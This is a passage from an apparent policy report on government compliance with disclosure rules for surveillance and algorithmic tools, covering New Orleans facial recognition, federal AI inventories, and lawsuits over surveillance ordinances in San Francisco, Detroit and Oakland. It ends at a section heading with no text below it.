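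CalMatters noted that the new list still omits several generative AI projects, including a state employees' assistant called Poppy and the university system's contract for ChatGPT. These omissions are probably not breaches, because a tool that drafts documents does not normally score or classify people. But whether the law covers a tool depends on how it is used. The university listed its discontinued experiment because one campus had used a customized GPT to help decide which job applicants met the minimum qualifications. If an employee used a general assistant for the same purpose, the law could cover that use, and the agency might not know about it.

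### Live facial recognition in New Orleans

Reporters have twice revealed how New Orleans police were using facial recognition. The city council banned the technology in December 2020, a month after reporters found that the police had been using it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*.

The council partly reversed the ban in 2022. Police could request searches for suspects in violent crimes, but could not use the technology for general surveillance. According to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022), the department had to send quarterly reports to the chair of a council committee, with the number of requests, information about each suspect and whether police made an arrest. This duty is looser than most disclosure mandates because the reports go to the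 council and not directly to the public.

For each search, an officer had to send a still image to a state-run center, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The police department's records for the council listed only one case since October 2022 in which this process led to an arrest.

The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) described a second, much busier route. Project NOLA, a private nonprofit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, had access to about 5,000 cameras, roughly 200 of them with facial recognition. When the software matched someone to Project NOLA's watch list, it sent the person's name and location to an app on some officers' phones.

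The reporters compared the department's reports to the council with police reports, court records, internal emails and Project NOLA's Facebook posts. They found that the cameras had played a role in dozens of arrests since early 2023, including the arrests of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. None of these cases appeared in the reports to the council. In most of the arrests for which the police supplied detailed records, officers did not mention facial recognition in their police reports.

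On Facebook, Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests. With the one official case added, the council would have heard about 1 of 35 arrests, or 3%, but this figure is unreliable. Lagarde told the newspaper that he posted only a small fraction of the matches, which would make the true share lower. A police sergeant, David Barnes, said that Lagarde sometimes overstated the technology's role, which would make it higher. *Face value* (Schirm, 2025), a local television report, gave a figure of at least 43 arrests in 2025 alone. The city did not track the number.

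The police department replied that it did not "own, rely on, manage, or condone" its members' use of AI connected with the cameras. On 8 April 2025, Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had asked Project NOLA to turn off the alerts after a captain raised concerns during a review. In February, the Post had begun requesting records about the alerts, so its inquiry may have prompted that review. Kirkpatrick also ordered a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches were wrong.

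People who know the ordinance disagree about whether the police broke it. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared an alert to a call from a neighbor who sees a crime through her window. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, told Schirm that the ordinance allows the police to use facial recognition results they did not request from a system they do not control. Sarah Whittington of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana told NPR, in *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), that the arrangement violated the ordinance because the law did not permit live facial recognition from an outside organization.

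Williams's comparison works best for unsolicited tips. It is less convincing when officers installed an app to receive alerts, and weaker still when a detective started the search. In one 2024 case, a detective investigating a snatched phone sent Lagarde still images of the suspect. Project NOLA said it used facial recognition to find a possible name, added the man to its watch list after police obtained a warrant, and alerted officers when a camera spotted him a few days later. Barnes said the detective had asked only for video. If Project NOLA's account is right, omitting the case from the council reports looks like a breach. Unsolicited alerts are also missing from the reports, but whether they count as police use is open to dispute.

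The reporting duty would be hard to apply to live cameras even if everyone agreed it covered them. Schirm reported that when Lagarde entered himself as a test subject and walked around the French Quarter, the system flagged him 74 times in 90 minutes. The police could count this as one search, 74 matches or thousands of scanned faces. The Washington Post's *New Orleans pushes to legalize police use of ‘facial surveillance’* (2025) noted that a proposed ordinance could theoretically require quarterly reports on millions of scans.

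A police official wrote that proposal, which would have allowed live alerts under new reporting rules. Its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police* reported that by December, Project NOLA had restored the police department's access to its camera network, while live alerts remained suspended. But Lagarde told NPR that his group kept track of whom the police were looking for and continued to send the department "unsolicited" tips. The tips may contain much the same information as the alerts, in a form that better fits the district attorney's argument.

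### Mobile Fortify and the annual inventory

US immigration agents used a facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, for months before the public inventory listed it, but this does not appear to have broken the inventory rule. The app lets an agent identify someone by pointing a phone's camera at their face or taking contactless fingerprints. 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* used leaked emails from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to reveal the app.

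According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's page *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced a privacy threshold analysis, an internal screening form, for the app on 1 February 2025, and 404 Media published its story on 26 June.

DHS released its 2025 inventory on 28 January 2026, the day agencies were due to begin publishing, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop found Mobile Fortify among the new entries, listed for both ICE and Customs and Border Protection. The inventory came almost a year after the privacy form and seven months after the leak.

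The official entry added DHS's description of the app as a way to compare faces and fingerprints with agency records and help agents verify identities. It also officially confirmed for the first time that the technology came from the NEC Corporation, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported.

The delay comes from the yearly schedule. If agencies start using tools at a steady rate, and each inventory includes every tool in use on the day it appears, the average new tool goes unlisted for six months. The wait can be longer because agencies send their lists to the White House's budget office before publishing them. If the last round's deadlines of 22 December for submission and 28 January for publication recur each year, an agency that launches a tool on 23 December could leave it off the public list for 13 months without breaking any rule.

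Earlier federal omissions are harder to explain by timing. FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem* compared large agencies' 2023 inventories with what those agencies had published elsewhere. The Transportation Security Administration listed one use, a tool for assessing COVID-19 risk at airports, but left out its facial recognition program. DHS, its parent department, did not reply to FedScoop's questions.

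The Small Business Administration reported no AI after searching its list of information systems. In the same month, it announced on its website that it was using AI to vet loan applications. A spokesperson said the first phase of the inventory had focused on tools for the agency's own efficiency. The executive order made no exception for tools that affect the public, so this looks like a coverage failure caused by a poorly designed search. Three years later, the agency's inspector general found another omission, also in a loan program.

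FedScoop found several AI projects in a 2022 presentation that were missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory. An agency spokesperson replied that they were still in development. That explanation was defensible because agencies had to list planned uses but not research and development, and the instructions did not clearly distinguish the two.

### Police purchasing in New York

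Purchase records can reveal a tool before a disclosure rule applies to it. In *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system*, Aronczyk (2026) reported for NPR that New York's police paid for and adopted surveillance systems without the public oversight that cities usually require.

Buying a tool this way does not in itself violate the POST Act, because the Act requires notice 90 days before a tool's first use, not before its purchase. The department could sign a contract and train its officers, and the public might learn of the tool only after the department had spent the money. Most San Francisco departments, by contrast, need approval before they seek funds.

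Contracts were a poor check on the NYPD's older policies because the department could cover a new tool with an old policy that did not name it. They are much more useful now that policies must name manufacturers and products. If a vendor appears in the purchase records but in none of the policies, a reporter has a good reason to ask why. The police may not have started using the product, may have lawfully withheld its name, or may have failed to disclose it.

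### How tools go unlisted

The same few explanations recur in these cases, and they differ in how easily a better rule could deal with them.

Narrow definitions are the most common explanation here. California's agencies decided for themselves which systems were high-risk, and an agency that reported none had little reason to expect anyone to question it. A central office could ask each agency to list every system that produces a score or recommendation about people, then decide for itself which ones the rules cover. Agencies would have more work, but someone outside the agency could see the doubtful cases. California's 2026 report does this to a limited extent by naming the withdrawn systems and giving each agency's reasons.

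Pilots are a harder case because an experiment on old data may affect nobody, but officials can also call a tool a pilot while using it on real people, sometimes for years. California's law avoids most of the problem by covering systems that agencies have only proposed. The federal distinction between planned uses and research made the Environmental Protection Agency's explanation possible.

A vendor's upgrade can also bring an agency's existing system under the disclosure rules. The California Science Center, a state museum, reported its camera system as high-risk, then withdrew the report after confirming that the automated features were off. The withdrawal was reasonable, but someone could bring the cameras under the rules by turning those features on in the settings, with no new contract to alert an auditor or reporter. Project NOLA had supplied New Orleans police with ordinary video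 for more than a decade before it added facial recognition. Asking agencies each year which features are active would catch more of these changes than reviewing systems at purchase.

Borrowed access leaves even fewer records, because the agency may not own, license or pay for anything. The Washington Post reported that officers in Austin and San Francisco got around their cities' facial recognition bans by asking police in neighboring towns to run searches. A rule can cover this if it applies to the results an agency receives as well as the tools it owns. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would require officers to log every request for and use of facial recognition, including through "any outside entity". That wording would plainly cover the detective's request in the phone case if it led to a facial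 recognition search. It might not cover an unsolicited tip unless the department treated acting on the tip as a use.

Security exemptions are the hardest to check because outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency is protecting an investigation or avoiding public debate. California's Department of Technology refused to give CalMatters a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, which the governor had ordered in 2023. Its security chief said releasing it would be an unnecessary risk. The Employment Development Department's reversal suggests that some of these claims are broader than necessary. An agency could at least publish the number of systems it has withheld and the legal ground for each. Readers would then know that the list is incomplete, and criminals would learn little.

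## What happens after a breach: lawsuits, spending controls and changes to the law

Even after an agency is shown to have left out a tool, it may not disclose it unless someone can compel it to, for example through a court order or by refusing its budget. Few disclosure rules for algorithmic tools give anyone that power. The main lawsuits come from a handful of American cities whose ordinances are stricter than most such rules, so enforcement is probably weaker elsewhere.

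### Who may sue

San Francisco's surveillance ordinance gives residents an explicit right to sue. The California Court of Appeal's *Williams v. City of San Francisco* (2023) quotes the provision, which lets "any person affected" by an alleged violation ask a court to declare that the city broke the law or to order it to comply. The person must first notify the city in writing and give it 30 days to fix the problem. The provision does not mention damages, but the city must pay a successful plaintiff's legal costs. Oakland's ordinance is broader because it lets anyone sue the city, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021).

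National rules are much harder to enforce in court. The US executive order that began the federal AI inventories includes the usual clause stating that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. Australia's transparency statements are required by government policy, not by statute. Australian courts mostly review decisions that officials make under legislation, so they are unlikely to review an agency's failure to publish a statement.

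Even a statutory duty may be unenforceable if nobody has standing, the right to bring the case. In US federal courts, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury of their own. The privacy group EPIC faced this obstacle in *EPIC v. Department of Commerce* (2019). The Commerce Department planned to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and EPIC argued that the department first had to complete and publish privacy impact assessments covering the new data. EPIC claimed that its members were injured by a loss of privacy and by the loss of information that the law entitled them to.

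The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both. It said that a missing assessment did not in itself expose anyone's answers, and that Congress had required the assessments to improve agencies' own decisions about personal data, not to give the public a general right to information. EPIC lost, but the court did not decide whether the department had broken the law.

This reasoning is a serious obstacle to enforcing disclosure mandates in court. When an agency publishes nothing, everyone loses the same information, and courts are least willing to hear claims about an injury that everyone shares.

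### Detroit's late report

Michigan's courts apply a looser test, and a group of Detroit residents passed it in 2025. Their case concerned ShotSpotter, which uses sensors to detect gunfire and sends the location to police. Detroit's 2021 ordinance requires a department that wants to buy surveillance technology to write a report on the tool's purpose, its effects on civil liberties and its use of data. The report must be on the city's website at least 14 days before any of the required public meetings about the purchase.

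The police acquired ShotSpotter in 2020, before the ordinance took effect. In 2022 they sought one contract to keep using the system for longer and another to expand the area it covered.

| Date in 2022 | Step | Days the report had been online |
|---|---|---|
| June to 12 September | Committee meetings on the contracts | 0 |
| 20 September | Full council discusses both contracts | 0 |
| 27 September | Council approves the extension | 0 |
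| 28 September | City posts the report | |
| 4 October | Council discusses the technology again | 6 |
| 11 October | Council approves the expansion | 13 |

The residents and a local nonprofit sued that November. Detroit's top lawyer argued that the council could approve the contracts whether or not it followed the ordinance, according to BridgeDetroit's *Detroit's lawyer says City Council doesn't need to follow surveillance law* (2023). The trial judge ruled for the city, finding that the report had been online for 14 days before the council approved the expansion. The usual way of counting gives 13 days, and the ordinance required 14 days before every meeting, not just the last vote.

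The appeals court reversed that part of the ruling by two votes to one. Judge Swartzle (2025), in *Eagan v City of Detroit*, wrote for the majority that the city had "repeatedly violated" the posting rule. The city had argued that the contracts were exempt because they covered a tool it already had. Swartzle wrote that the exemption applied only to technology the council had approved under the ordinance, and the council had not approved ShotSpotter that way in 2020.

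The majority found that the residents had standing because several of them lived in a precinct with ShotSpotter, which monitored them and not people elsewhere in Detroit. Judge Kirsten Frank Kelly dissented in *Eagan v City of Detroit* (2025). She compared the sensors to a neighbor who hears a shot and calls the police, and she thought the residents' real injury, not being properly informed, was the same for everyone in the city.

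Kelly's description of the injury seems more accurate, since the residents were complaining about a late document. But her conclusion would leave almost nobody able to enforce the ordinance. Under the majority's approach, oddly, a tool that covers the whole city could be safer from lawsuits than one that covers a few streets. If the police had put sensors in every neighborhood, the residents would have found it harder to show that the system affected them differently from other people.

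The residents also argued that the report was inadequate. They lost that point because every answer covered its required subject, even if some were brief, and the residents could cite no standard in the ordinance for how much detail was enough. A judge can check a date much more easily than rule on whether a document is informative, so lawsuits are likely to enforce filing better than content.

The residents' victory may have little practical effect. The majority wrote that it was "not at all clear" that the ordinance offered any remedy, and left that question to the trial court, along with the city's arguments that the residents had sued too late and that a ruling could no longer help them. BridgeDetroit reported that Detroit's current top lawyer, Conrad Mallett, said the decision did not void the use of ShotSpotter, and that the $7 million expansion contract was due to expire on 30 June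 2026. The appeals court ruled three years after the council approved that contract and less than nine months before it was due to expire. The Detroit News' *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech* reported that police later said they would seek bids to replace the system. A replacement could leave a court with even less to undo.

### San Francisco's two lawsuits

The first major suit under San Francisco's ordinance ended without resolving the main question. In 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, a business association in Union Square gave police live access to its network of more than 400 cameras. The Board of Supervisors had not approved this. Three activists sued that October, represented by the ACLU of Northern California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

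The ACLU of Northern California's *Williams v. City and County of San Francisco (Illegal Surveillance)* (2020) calls the surveillance live mass surveillance of protesters, but the trial court found that an officer had looked at the feed several times to check for crowds and had seen "no activity". Either could count as use of an unapproved tool, but the city won in February 2022 because the ordinance's allowance for older tools applied. The police had borrowed the same cameras for the Pride celebration in June 2019, weeks before the ordinance took effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. San Francisco* gives the same account of the ruling.

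While the activists appealed, the Board approved a policy that let police use private cameras. The California Court of Appeal then dismissed the case as moot, meaning that a ruling could no longer give the activists anything. They had asked only for a declaration and an order to stop. The court said the police department's conduct "remains the same", but the new rules no longer required the police to stop.

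A city can therefore escape such a lawsuit by approving the tool after the fact. The late approval still did some good, because the Board held a public debate and set new limits. But the police faced no consequence for using the tool before it was approved, and a department that expects eventual approval has little reason to wait for it.

The second suit, filed in July 2024 by the nonprofit Secure Justice, concerns missing paperwork on a much larger scale. The group's director, Brian Hofer, helped draft the ordinance. It had written to the police in June 2023, alleging that they had not submitted required policies on time. According to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*, the group alleges at least 60 violations, including 42 use policies that the police had failed to submit for four years. The city's auditors later counted 22 police tools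 from before 2019 without an approved policy. The lower count may partly reflect the exemptions that voters gave the police in 2024.

Secure Justice also alleges that the police avoided the city's ban on facial recognition by having other agencies run the searches. The complaint, quoted in 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), names the police in neighboring Daly City and a regional intelligence center. The police had already admitted to getting around the ban six times and blamed most of these cases on two officers.

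The case was still ongoing in autumn 2025, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By then the Board had weakened one of the lawsuit's main claims by deleting, in December 2024, the deadline for submitting policies on older tools. A court that followed the reasoning in *Williams* could find that there was no longer any late filing to correct. That argument would not defeat the facial recognition claims, because the ban remains in force for most purposes.

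### Oakland's broken settlement

Hofer and Secure Justice sued Oakland in September 2021, in a case mostly about conduct. Hofer then chaired the city's Privacy Advisory Commission, which reviews surveillance proposals for the council, but he sued as an individual.

Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021) compares what the police promised in their license plate reader policy with what they did.

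- The policy promised audits. The police produced none for 2016, 2017 or 2018 and, according to the petition, admitted at a commission meeting that they had not done any.
- The policy required the police to destroy plate data after six months. They began keeping it for two years in 2019, and acknowledged this in writing.
- The police gave the Federal Bureau of Investigation access to the data without following the policy's procedure for requests, which they also acknowledged.

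The petition is one side's account, but it relies heavily on the department's admissions, which makes it better evidence than most complaints. It also shows why specific policies matter. Oakland's policy, unlike New York's, set a firm limit, so anyone who learned of the two-year practice could tell that it broke the policy.

Secure Justice asked the court to make the police either destroy the older data or propose a policy change and accept the council's decision. The city settled in 2024 and promised to follow a revised order on plate readers. In November 2025 Secure Justice sued again, alleging that the city had broken the revised rules "from the first day", according to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025). In the new petition, Secure Justice cites audit logs showing millions of searches by outside agencies and asks the court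 to stop Oakland from using the readers at all.

The allegations are unproven, and the city had not responded publicly when the suit was filed. If they are true, a lawsuit and a settlement failed to change how the police handled the data. The council still voted to buy equipment for a larger network a month after the second suit, as Local News Matters reported in *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025).

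### Britain's spending controls

A finance office can act much faster than a court, and it controls money the department wants. In February 2025 the British government added the ATRS, its standard for records of algorithmic tools, to its digital spending controls. Departments must follow these controls to get technology spending approved. They now "must publish a record" for any algorithmic tool involved in decisions with public impact, according to the new instruction quoted by PublicTechnology, a news site on government IT.

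This raises the penalty for a missing record in the deterrence inequality, without requiring a new law or a plaintiff. The US government once similarly tied privacy assessments to budget requests.

Filing in the British register slowed after the new control took effect, so the totals do not show that the control raised filing. Departments published almost 30 records in the two months before the change, or about 15 a month. The register then grew from 47 records that February to 125 at the end of 2025 or later, an increase of at most about eight a month.

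The slowdown doesn't show that the control failed either. Departments may have published the easiest records first, and publication might have slowed even more without the control. Officials were also helping and pressing departments throughout 2025, so the control's effect is hard to isolate. Better evidence would be a count of spending requests that officials refused or delayed because a record was missing.

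The control is also hard to apply to tools that staff built themselves or that a department has already paid for. Departments often need spending approval before a tool exists, but the record is not due until the pilot stage, so the approving official may have to accept a promise to publish it later. The spending rules offer "earned autonomy" to departments that assess their own projects rigorously, which could leave some of them checking their own compliance.

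### When lawmakers change the rule

Lawmakers can also rewrite a disclosure rule when they learn that an agency is not following it. New York's council tightened its law in 2025 after the police rejected an auditor's recommendations. San Francisco has mostly loosened its law.

In 2022, Mayor London Breed proposed a ballot measure to loosen the ordinance, but withdrew it after the ACLU of Northern California and its allies campaigned against it. Her second attempt, Proposition E, passed in March 2024 with 54% of the vote, according to Xpress Magazine's *Surveillance City*. It gave the police a year to try new tools before submitting a policy, and exempted body cameras, fixed cameras in public places and drones in vehicle pursuits, even if the drones use facial recognition. A new public camera now needs only the police chief's authorization.

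The San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 10 to 0 that December to make further changes, which are set out in its *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments*. Aaron Peskin, who had sponsored the original law, also sponsored these changes.

| Subject | Before December 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for tools in use before the 2019 law | Due within 180 days, with possible extensions | No deadline |
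| Who writes a use policy | The Committee on Information Technology | The department that uses the tool |
| Reports on how a tool is used | Every year, for each tool | Every two years, in one report for the whole department |
| Data shared with outside bodies | The report names recipients and types of data | Not required |
| Breaches of a use policy | General, aggregate information | The nature, place and date of each breach |
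| Tools still without a policy | No regular count | A public count every six months |

The rules in the last two rows are stricter than the old law. The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology has so far kept to the new schedule. Its *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2025) came out on 1 March, and the next on 2 September.

The Board's decision to drop the requirement to report data sharing (fourth row) looks unfortunate in hindsight. Seven months later, in July 2025, it emerged that police in San Francisco and Oakland had shared license plate data with federal agencies. The old report might not have revealed this, since The Voice of San Francisco suggests the cause may have been wrongly set permissions in the vendor's software, and a department can't report sharing it doesn't know about. But having to report each year would have given someone a reason to check.

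In July 2026 the Board also cut the city's audit of surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Mission Local (2026) reported that the change was part of a 362-page ordinance to streamline the city's code, which passed by 7 votes to 4. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits were crucial to protecting civil liberties. Another opponent, Myrna Melgar, agreed with the substance but objected to deciding so many things at once, so the vote does not clearly show where supervisors stood on surveillance. The city had already fallen behind the annual schedule, as its auditor reviewed the system in 2021 and then not again until 2025.

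San Diego's changes to its ordinance are harder to classify. The city revised the definitions in 2024, and under the amended ordinance the council can authorize a tool by adopting a "legally enforceable" use policy. That December three residents sued, alleging that the city had used surveillance technology at Comic-Con and other large events without the usual approval, according to KPBS's *Lawsuit alleges San Diego's use of surveillance tech violates trust ordinance* (2024). In their *Verified Complaint for Damages and Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, the residents, Irani, Hall and Wahlstrom, seek money as well as court orders. If they can win damages, the city could not do what San Francisco did and make the whole case moot by approving the technology afterwards.

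### The argument over loosening

The best case for a lighter rule comes from San Francisco's own auditors. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) points out that a device that anonymously counts people entering a park goes through the same approval process as a drone that can recognize faces. A department that waits years for approval of a harmless counter will reasonably conclude that the rule is badly designed. The city received no extra money to run the approval process and assigned one full-time employee to it, while San Jose's privacy and AI team had four full-time employees and one part-timer. Some of the steps also duplicated the normal process for passing a city law, so skipping them did little harm.

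This is an argument for lighter treatment of low-risk tools, but the city has mostly loosened the rule in other ways. Proposition E exempted tools because the police used them. The district attorney and the sheriff together have another 48 exempt tools, including facial recognition software, because state law limits how far a city can regulate those offices. GPS trackers are exempt when the sheriff uses them but not when the police do. The auditors concluded that the city may be spending effort on low-risk uses while exempting high-risk ones.

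They recommended that the Board amend the ordinance to match oversight to risk. The Board declined, replying that the city already used a risk-based approach in practice. It also said that it treated all surveillance technologies as having risk, which is hard to reconcile with the first answer.

In September 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues introduced a bill to stop plaintiffs who win lawsuits under the law from recovering their legal fees. Dorsey, a former police spokesman, argued that the fees encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits" that had already wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also accused Hofer, who had helped write the law, of self-dealing because he could now profit from suing under it.

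Only plaintiffs who win can collect fees, so the word "baseless" doesn't fit the fee rule well. The city must still pay its own lawyers to fight weak claims, but removing the fees would also discourage strong ones. Dorsey's point about self-dealing is fairer, although the expertise that helped Hofer draft the law probably also helps him notice when the city breaks it.

EFF opposed the bill because officials rarely have the resources, or the desire, to police their colleagues, and residents usually can't sue without a lawyer. It noted that fee awards are routine in civil rights, labor and environmental law. EFF's argument seems right, especially when plaintiffs suing under the ordinance can expect a court order at most. Without fee awards, a resident would have to pay for years of litigation to make the police publish a document.

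EFF also claims that more police would follow the rules if they faced enforcement, but this has less support. Its example is a state law on military equipment that had no enforcement mechanism and that, according to EFF, the San Francisco police knowingly ignored. However, the same department built up its backlog of missing policies under an ordinance that could be enforced through lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit may have kept compliance from being worse, but it clearly did not produce full compliance.

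Loosening a rule also changes what counts as compliance. After December 2024, San Francisco departments with older tools no longer had a deadline to meet. The city's filing record therefore improved on paper that month, though no department had to write a policy.

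## Whether disclosure changed what agencies deployed

A disclosure mandate affects deployment only if it changes an agency's decisions about buying, using, limiting or dropping a tool. A police department that publishes a missing use policy under court order can go on using the same cameras in the same way. A change in deployment after a mandate began does not by itself show that the mandate caused it, because agencies also change their tools when prices fall, budgets shrink, courts intervene or voters elect a new mayor.

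### The comparison that would prove an effect

The most convincing study would compare cities that passed a surveillance technology ordinance with similar cities that did not, before and after the ordinance. The invented figures below show how this comparison would work and how it could go wrong.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in use, city with an ordinance | 30 | 30 | 0 |
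| Tools in use, city without one | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Tools outsiders can find, city with an ordinance | 18 | 27 | +9 |
| Tools outsiders can find, city without one | 18 | 24 | +6 |

If both cities would otherwise have added tools at the same rate, the ordinance prevented the first city from adding ten. Someone who looked only at that city would see no change in the number of tools and conclude that the ordinance had no effect.

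A researcher who relied on public information would make a worse mistake. In this example, outsiders can normally find 60% of a city's tools, but they can find 90% once the ordinance makes the police disclose them. The city with the ordinance would therefore seem to have added three more tools than the other city. To avoid this, the researcher would need a source that covers both cities equally well, such as purchase records.

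Cities that pass ordinances may also have been more cautious to begin with. Berkeley, California, imposed a one-year moratorium on police drones in 2015, three years before it passed its ordinance, so its police might have bought fewer tools than other departments even without it.

No published study appears to have made this comparison between cities or between national agencies. The closest is *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler, 2020), which surveyed places that already had ordinances. It found active oversight in seven of the 14 and none in four. Two ordinances were too new to judge, and Fidler could not verify what had happened in Nashville.

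The four inactive places were mostly small, and Fidler suggests that their police may have had little surveillance to review. Police could also have dropped their plans because they wanted to avoid the review, which would be an effect of the ordinance, or bought tools without telling anyone, which would violate it.

*New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), a report for the campaign group S.T.O.P., found early signs that ordinances had increased transparency and local control. It left open whether transparency reduces surveillance and called for more research. S.T.O.P. would have welcomed evidence of a reduction, so this caution probably means the group had none.

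Researchers could also study this question by looking at changes to existing ordinances. San Diego amended its law in 2024 to exempt tools such as databases and security cameras from public review, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). A researcher could compare the police department's purchases of exempt tools with its purchases of tools that still need review. If only the exempt purchases jumped after the change, that would suggest that review had been holding them back, unless the police had delayed them until the exemption took effect.

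### How often councils reject tools

Councils that can reject surveillance tools seem to do so rarely. The four cities in the table have some record of decisions, but they are not a representative sample.

| City | Approved | Rejected | Withdrawn or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, through 2025 | 30 technologies | None listed | 1 |
| San Diego police, December 2025 | 54 use policies | None | Unknown |
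| Oakland, by early 2021 | 7 technologies | None reported | At least 1 proposal, possibly later |
| Somerville, Massachusetts | Unknown | Unknown | 2 |

The Seattle figures come from the City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register*, which covers tools ranging from police license plate readers to the spotting scopes that the electric utility uses to read distant meters. Thirty approvals out of 31 proposals would be a 97% approval rate, but the register lists adopted reports, so it might not show proposals that the council rejected.

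A high approval rate can mean either that the council approves whatever the police send it or that the police drop or soften their most controversial proposals before the council sees them. Suppose a police department is interested in 20 tools. It abandons four because it expects the council to object, and removes facial recognition from three others. The council then approves all 16 that remain. The approval rate is 100%, yet the ordinance has changed the department's plans for seven of the 20 tools. If the department had submitted all 20 unchanged and the council had approved them all, the rate would also be 100%, but the ordinance would not have changed what the department deployed.

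Researchers can't use vote counts to tell these cases apart, but they could use vendors' quotes, budget requests and early drafts, which show what the police wanted before they wrote a proposal for the council.

### Overruled advisers and revised proposals

The record of the cities' advisory boards somewhat supports the rubber-stamp explanation. Seattle's ordinance created a Community Surveillance Working Group to assess each tool's effect on civil liberties, but the council can ignore its advice without explaining why. Police could keep license plate data for 90 days, and the group asked the city to halve that period. The council kept it at 90 days, although the final policy limited access to specific criminal investigations.

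South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023) quotes a local security researcher, Cynthia Spiess, on a later round of reviews. She said the city's chief technology officer had adopted none of the group's recommendations, saying that existing policies or the impact reports already dealt with them. The Urbanist reported that the council approved a pilot of police cameras and a real-time crime center in 2024, even though the group did not support it.

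When Seattle later expanded the cameras, the council added one limit. The city must pause its use of video surveillance for 60 days if federal authorities try to subpoena footage for an immigration case, according to KUOW's *Seattle expands video surveillance despite public concerns about potential abuse*. The council voted down amendments that would have kept the cameras out of certain neighborhoods or restricted them to busy intersections.

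San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board has had similar trouble. In 2023 it advised the city council to reject license plate readers and streetlights with cameras ("smart streetlights") because the police had not provided critical information that the ordinance required, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023). The police got the equipment anyway and now use 500 streetlight cameras.

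In November 2025 the board reviewed the police department's annual report on the plate readers, which Flock Safety supplies. It recommended that the city stop using the readers until the police had corrected the report, according to minutes from the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026). A week later, a council committee voted unanimously to ignore that advice, 10News reported.

The disagreement may have been narrower than this suggests. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), a memo dated the day of the board's meeting, recommends approving the readers on condition that the police make the corrections. The minutes record an amended version, so the board apparently toughened the wording during the meeting. The police could have kept the readers under either version by correcting the report.

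On 9 December the full council approved 54 policies for surveillance tools the police already had, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025). Five members voted for the plate reader policy, two voted against it and one abstained. Members discussed the policies for more than two hours. Two hours is just over two minutes per policy, and much of the debate was about Flock.

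The review also appears to have changed how San Diego uses the readers. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the dozens of new rules the board had asked for, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). Police chief Scott Wahl said the department had expanded its audits, improved public reporting and tightened its rules on sharing data. The council agreed to reconsider the system's funding, about $2 million a year, after the annual review that the ordinance requires.

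These changes probably count as a modest effect on deployment, because the police made them while working with a board that reviews surveillance tools. But "consider" commits the police to very little, and Wahl had an obvious interest in presenting the changes as substantial just before the vote. State law already prohibited sharing plate data with federal agencies, so some of the new wording may only repeat an existing duty.

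Oakland is a clearer case of narrowing. In December 2020, after three debates in the city's Privacy Advisory Commission, the council approved police drones but limited purchases to models with only the capabilities that the use policy allowed, as DeGroff and Cahn describe. This limit keeps police from using prohibited features even if they ignore the policy, because the drones lack them. The council also barred the police from spending city funds on the drones.

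### San Diego's moving deadline

The deadline in San Diego's original law put the most pressure on agencies. The council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022 and gave departments a year to identify their existing tools, hold community meetings and win approval for each tool, according to KPBS (2024). StateScoop reported that city agencies had more than 300 tools that needed this review to stay in use after September 2023.

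No tool had completed San Diego's surveillance technology review by July 2023 (Wray, 2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*). The city council voted unanimously to move the deadline to September 2026. In January 2024 the council narrowed the ordinance, partly at the urging of Mayor Todd Gloria, who considered it too broad.

If the council had enforced the original deadline, the city would have had to switch off hundreds of tools, some of them presumably harmless or essential. The council instead changed the rule, much as San Francisco's supervisors later did with their own deadline for older tools.

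According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026), members agreed in April to divide up their work on the police department's 54 technologies. The ordinance requires annual reviews, so the same volunteers may have to re-examine dozens of tools every year. A board with that workload is unlikely to look closely at most of them.

### Why cities dropped tools

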